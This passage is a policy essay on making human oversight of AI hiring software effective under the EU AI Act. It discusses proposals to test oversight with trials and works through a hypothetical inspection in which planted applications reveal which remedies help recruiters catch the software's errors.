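The German public enquiry on the draft oversight standard closed on 7 October 2026, DIN reports. The finished standard on quality management is a rough guide to how long the remaining steps will take. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, according to ETUC, and the Official Journal cited it about eight and a half months later. At that pace, the oversight standard would be ready in late June 2027, about five months before the rules for hiring software apply. Until then, providers can use guidance such as that from Spain's AI authority, AESIA (2025), but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

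Laux and Ruschemeier want standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. This would cover other biases, such as algorithm aversion, and keep the standards current, but it would also leave vendors to interpret an unsettled field. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing every oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that the EU would require something so expensive. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist that psychologists have verified.

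### Walter's proposal to test oversight first

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, proposed mandatory tests of human oversight while the Act was still a draft. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) argues that nobody should rely on oversight for a high-risk use until a test has shown that it prevents harm in that use. The simplest test compares the results of decisions made under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, Walter recommends randomised controlled trials as part of the conformity assessment.

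The vendor could run such a trial with applications whose correct outcomes experts had agreed on in advance. It would randomly assign recruiters to different versions of the screen, then compare their decisions with the software's recommendations.

Walter wants the tests to measure separately whether people can judge the quality of advice and whether they can overrule it. He cites an experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton, in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions, so he suggests testing feedback too. A vendor that only asked recruiters whether they had spotted a problem could overestimate how many errors they would correct.

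The legislators did not adopt the proposal. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the vendor must include an assessment of its oversight measures in the technical documentation. However, the Act does not expressly require a trial with users. Even if it did, a vendor testing its own product could plant only obvious errors and report a high catch rate. An authority could prevent this by keeping its own test cases secret until the trial begins.

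### Objections to testing

The most obvious objection is cost, and a cheap test may be too small to be useful. If recruiters catch two of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Larger trials take more of the recruiters' time, and Langer and colleagues point out that small companies often lack the expertise to design and interpret them. They suggest starting with a checklist and running a test if the result is unclear. This is a reasonable way to save money on low-stakes uses. In hiring, it would miss an employer whose paperwork is perfect but whose recruiters are inattentive, so authorities should also test some deployers that pass the checklist.

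Test conditions can also be artificial. Recruiters who know about a trial may try harder than usual, and they may become suspicious if every third ranking is wrong. The retailer can avoid both problems by hiding a few invented applications among real ones. If 20 recruiters each review 100 applications a week and one application in 50 is invented, the retailer could collect 160 test cases in four weeks. A business with one recruiter would need 80 weeks to collect as many, so small employers would have to rely largely on tests at other companies.

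But results from one company may not apply to another. A vendor might test its system on rested recruiters with plenty of time, while the retailer's recruiters may be tired and rushed. A successful trial therefore doesn't prove that oversight works everywhere, and the retailer still has to check its own staff. A failed trial is stronger evidence, because Article 14 requires the vendor to supply a system that people *can* effectively oversee. If recruiters miss most errors even under good conditions, the vendor hasn't supplied one.

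A test result can also become outdated. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) recommends re-evaluating oversight whenever the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. A full trial after every minor update would be excessive, but the retailer could keep planting a few applications each week and run a larger test if the catch rate fell.

### Checks by other people and institutions

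Laux's principle of institutionalised distrust and Green's proposal that organisations prove their oversight works before using a system both reduce dependence on an individual overseer. Under Laux's approach, neither the retailer's recruiter nor her manager would alone judge how well she works. A separate team could reread a sample of rejections without seeing the ranking or her decision.

The AI Act comes closest to Green's proposal in Article 27, which requires public bodies and some companies to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out oversight, but need not prove that the oversight will catch errors. According to ETUC, a guide to these assessments by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Denmark's human rights institute recommends involving the people affected and being open with the public. Involving job applicants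 could reveal harms that a vendor overlooked.

An ordinary retailer is exempt from this assessment, though it could ask an outside auditor or employee representatives to review its oversight. These reviewers would still need test results, because training certificates alone don't show whether recruiters catch errors. Institutional checks are therefore most useful for deciding who designs the test, who sees the results and who can stop the system if the results are bad.

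### An inspection of the retailer

Suppose a trade union complains that the retailer's recruiters simply approve the software's lists. The market surveillance authority obtains six months of logs and draws a random sample of 400 rejections. Recruiters had opened 60 of these applications, typically for 25 seconds. The authority now knows that 340 of the applicants in the sample received no individual review, but it does not know how many errors a review would have caught.

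The authority therefore asks the retailer to let it submit invented applications for real vacancies. It may need the retailer's consent because the Act does not expressly empower an authority to test a deployer's staff in this way. The retailer's management knows about the test, but the recruiters do not. The retailer removes the invented applicants before sending invitations and reconsiders any real applicant they displaced.

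The planted errors should resemble those the system could really make. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide AI-assisted hiring into five stages: extracting information from the CV, converting it into numbers, scoring the applicant, drawing up a shortlist and making the final decision. The authority plants 40 cases of each of four errors:

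- the software misses a skill that the CV clearly lists;
- it fails to recognise a foreign diploma;
- it marks an applicant down too heavily for a career break;
- it ranks a qualified woman slightly too low because of many small factors.

The authority also plants 160 correctly ranked applications to count mistaken overrides. It repeats the test three times with new applications, adding one improvement each time. In the first repeat, recruiters get three minutes for every application. In the second, they also get instructions describing the system's known weaknesses, including its trouble with foreign diplomas. In the third, they also get a redesigned screen that shows how much each career break lowered the ranking.

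| Planted error (40 of each) | Usual conditions | More time | More time and new instructions | More time, new instructions and new screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed skill | 9 caught | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Foreign diploma | 3 | 6 | 31 | 32 |
| Career break | 2 | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| Small penalty for women | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total caught, of 160 | 16 | 47 | 75 | 100 |

Under usual conditions, recruiters catch 10% of the planted errors and override four of the 160 correct rankings (2.5%). If 10% of the system's real recommendations are wrong and recruiters perform as they did in the test, their review raises the error rate to 11.25%. With all three improvements, they catch 62.5% of the errors and override eight correct rankings (5%), which would reduce the error rate to 8.25%. These estimates depend on how closely the planted errors match the real ones. The overall error rate also doesn't show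 that women gain almost no protection from the small penalty.

### Which remedy fits which fault

Understaffing is the main reason recruiters miss skills, since extra time alone raised the number they caught from nine to 33. The retailer should hire more recruiters or use the ranking for fewer vacancies. The authority could check this finding at another retailer that uses the same software. If recruiters there catch most of the missed skills in their ordinary work, the software is not what prevents recruiters from catching them.

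The retailer has probably breached its duty to support its overseers, and the authority can fine it for that. The authority's power to order the retailer to hire people is less clear, because Article 79 concerns bringing the *system* into compliance. It could more plausibly limit use of the ranking to the number of applications that the existing recruiters can review properly. If the vendor stated in its instructions that 25 seconds was enough, it is also at fault.

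Recruiters missed the software's errors on foreign diplomas because the instructions were inadequate. Even those with enough time missed most of these errors until somebody told them what to look for. The vendor should send corrected instructions to all its customers, which it can do within the 15 working days that Article 79 allows. It should also improve the software so that recruiters no longer have to correct the same mistake by hand.

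The vendor may blame the company that supplied its general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues warn that such suppliers can leave vendors without the technical information they need, which makes it harder for deployers to oversee the system. But the vendor remains responsible for the finished product, and it could have discovered this weakness by testing the system with foreign CVs.

Correcting the career-break errors requires a redesign of the screen. The original did not show recruiters that a break had moved an applicant down so many places, and neither time nor instructions made up for the missing information. Designing and testing a new screen will probably take longer than 15 working days. Until it is ready, the vendor could restrict the system's use by preventing it from ranking applicants with career breaks, and the retailer could have recruiters assess those applicants without a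 score.

None of the improvements helped recruiters notice the small penalty for women, so more staff or another warning would waste money. The vendor has to remove the bias from the model, and the retailer should stop using the ranking until someone independent has tested the repair. If the vendor can't remove the bias, the authority should order it to withdraw the system from sale and recall it from existing customers.

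The vendor or the retailer could challenge some of these conclusions. The authority tested the new instructions only after giving recruiters more time, so it doesn't know whether instructions alone would have worked. Recruiters may also have improved with practice or realised that someone was testing them. To rule out these explanations, the authority could randomly assign recruiters to all eight combinations of the three improvements, though it would need a much larger test.

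The results should not be used to punish individual recruiters, since even the best of them would have struggled under the usual conditions. The authority can ask for team results without names. After the remedies are in place, it should repeat the test under normal working conditions, with a pass mark it has set in advance.

### If no design makes oversight work

One of the unanswered questions Gaube and colleagues list for the field is what should happen when effective oversight is impossible. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter proposes limiting or prohibiting oversight that fails or makes decisions worse. In The Parliament Magazine, he argues that a system should not be used in its current form if it has biases that oversight can't prevent. These two answers are compatible if the choice between them depends on how well the system performs without an overseer.

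Stronger technical safeguards can prevent an error before it harms any applicant. The vendor could remove the bias from the model, block automatic rejection of any CV the software can't fully read, and use a differently built model to check the results. These safeguards work equally well on the first application of the day and the five-hundredth. They also leave less for oversight to do, as Article 14 intends. But someone has to foresee the problem, a second model may share the first one's bias, and technical safeguards can't settle what counts as fair.

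Full automation with audit and appeal makes sense when the system is more accurate than the people checking it. Removing the recruiter's routine review would then prevent more errors than it let through, and the retailer could no longer use her approval to avoid responsibility. She could also spend her time on appeals instead. Glancing at 10,000 applications for 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. If 400 rejected applicants appealed, she could use those hours to spend twelve and a half minutes with each of them, investigating a specific complaint. Meanwhile, auditors could look for group bias that no single application reveals.

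But appeals help only people who suspect a mistake, and a successful appeal means little if the job has gone to someone else. The retailer would have to keep some interview places open until the appeals were over. It would also need a ground under the GDPR for making solely automated decisions. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, so the EU would probably have to amend the Act before a retailer could rely on audits and appeals alone.

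The argument for not using the system at all is that a retailer that can't show its hiring software is safe shouldn't make applicants bear the risk, especially when recruiters can read the applications themselves. The Act may already require this. If the vendor judged the remaining risk acceptable because it expected recruiters to catch errors, and tests show that they don't, it no longer has a basis for that judgement. The main objection is that recruiters working alone may discriminate more than the software does, so a ban could expose applicants to more bias.

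The small penalty for women is reason enough for the retailer to stop using the ranking now. If the vendor repairs the model and an independent test shows it is fairer and more accurate than the retailer's recruiters, not using it would be hard to justify. The retailer would then do better to have its recruiters concentrate on borderline cases, random samples and appeals than glance at every list. Under the current Act, it would still have to give them the power to override any result and stop the system.
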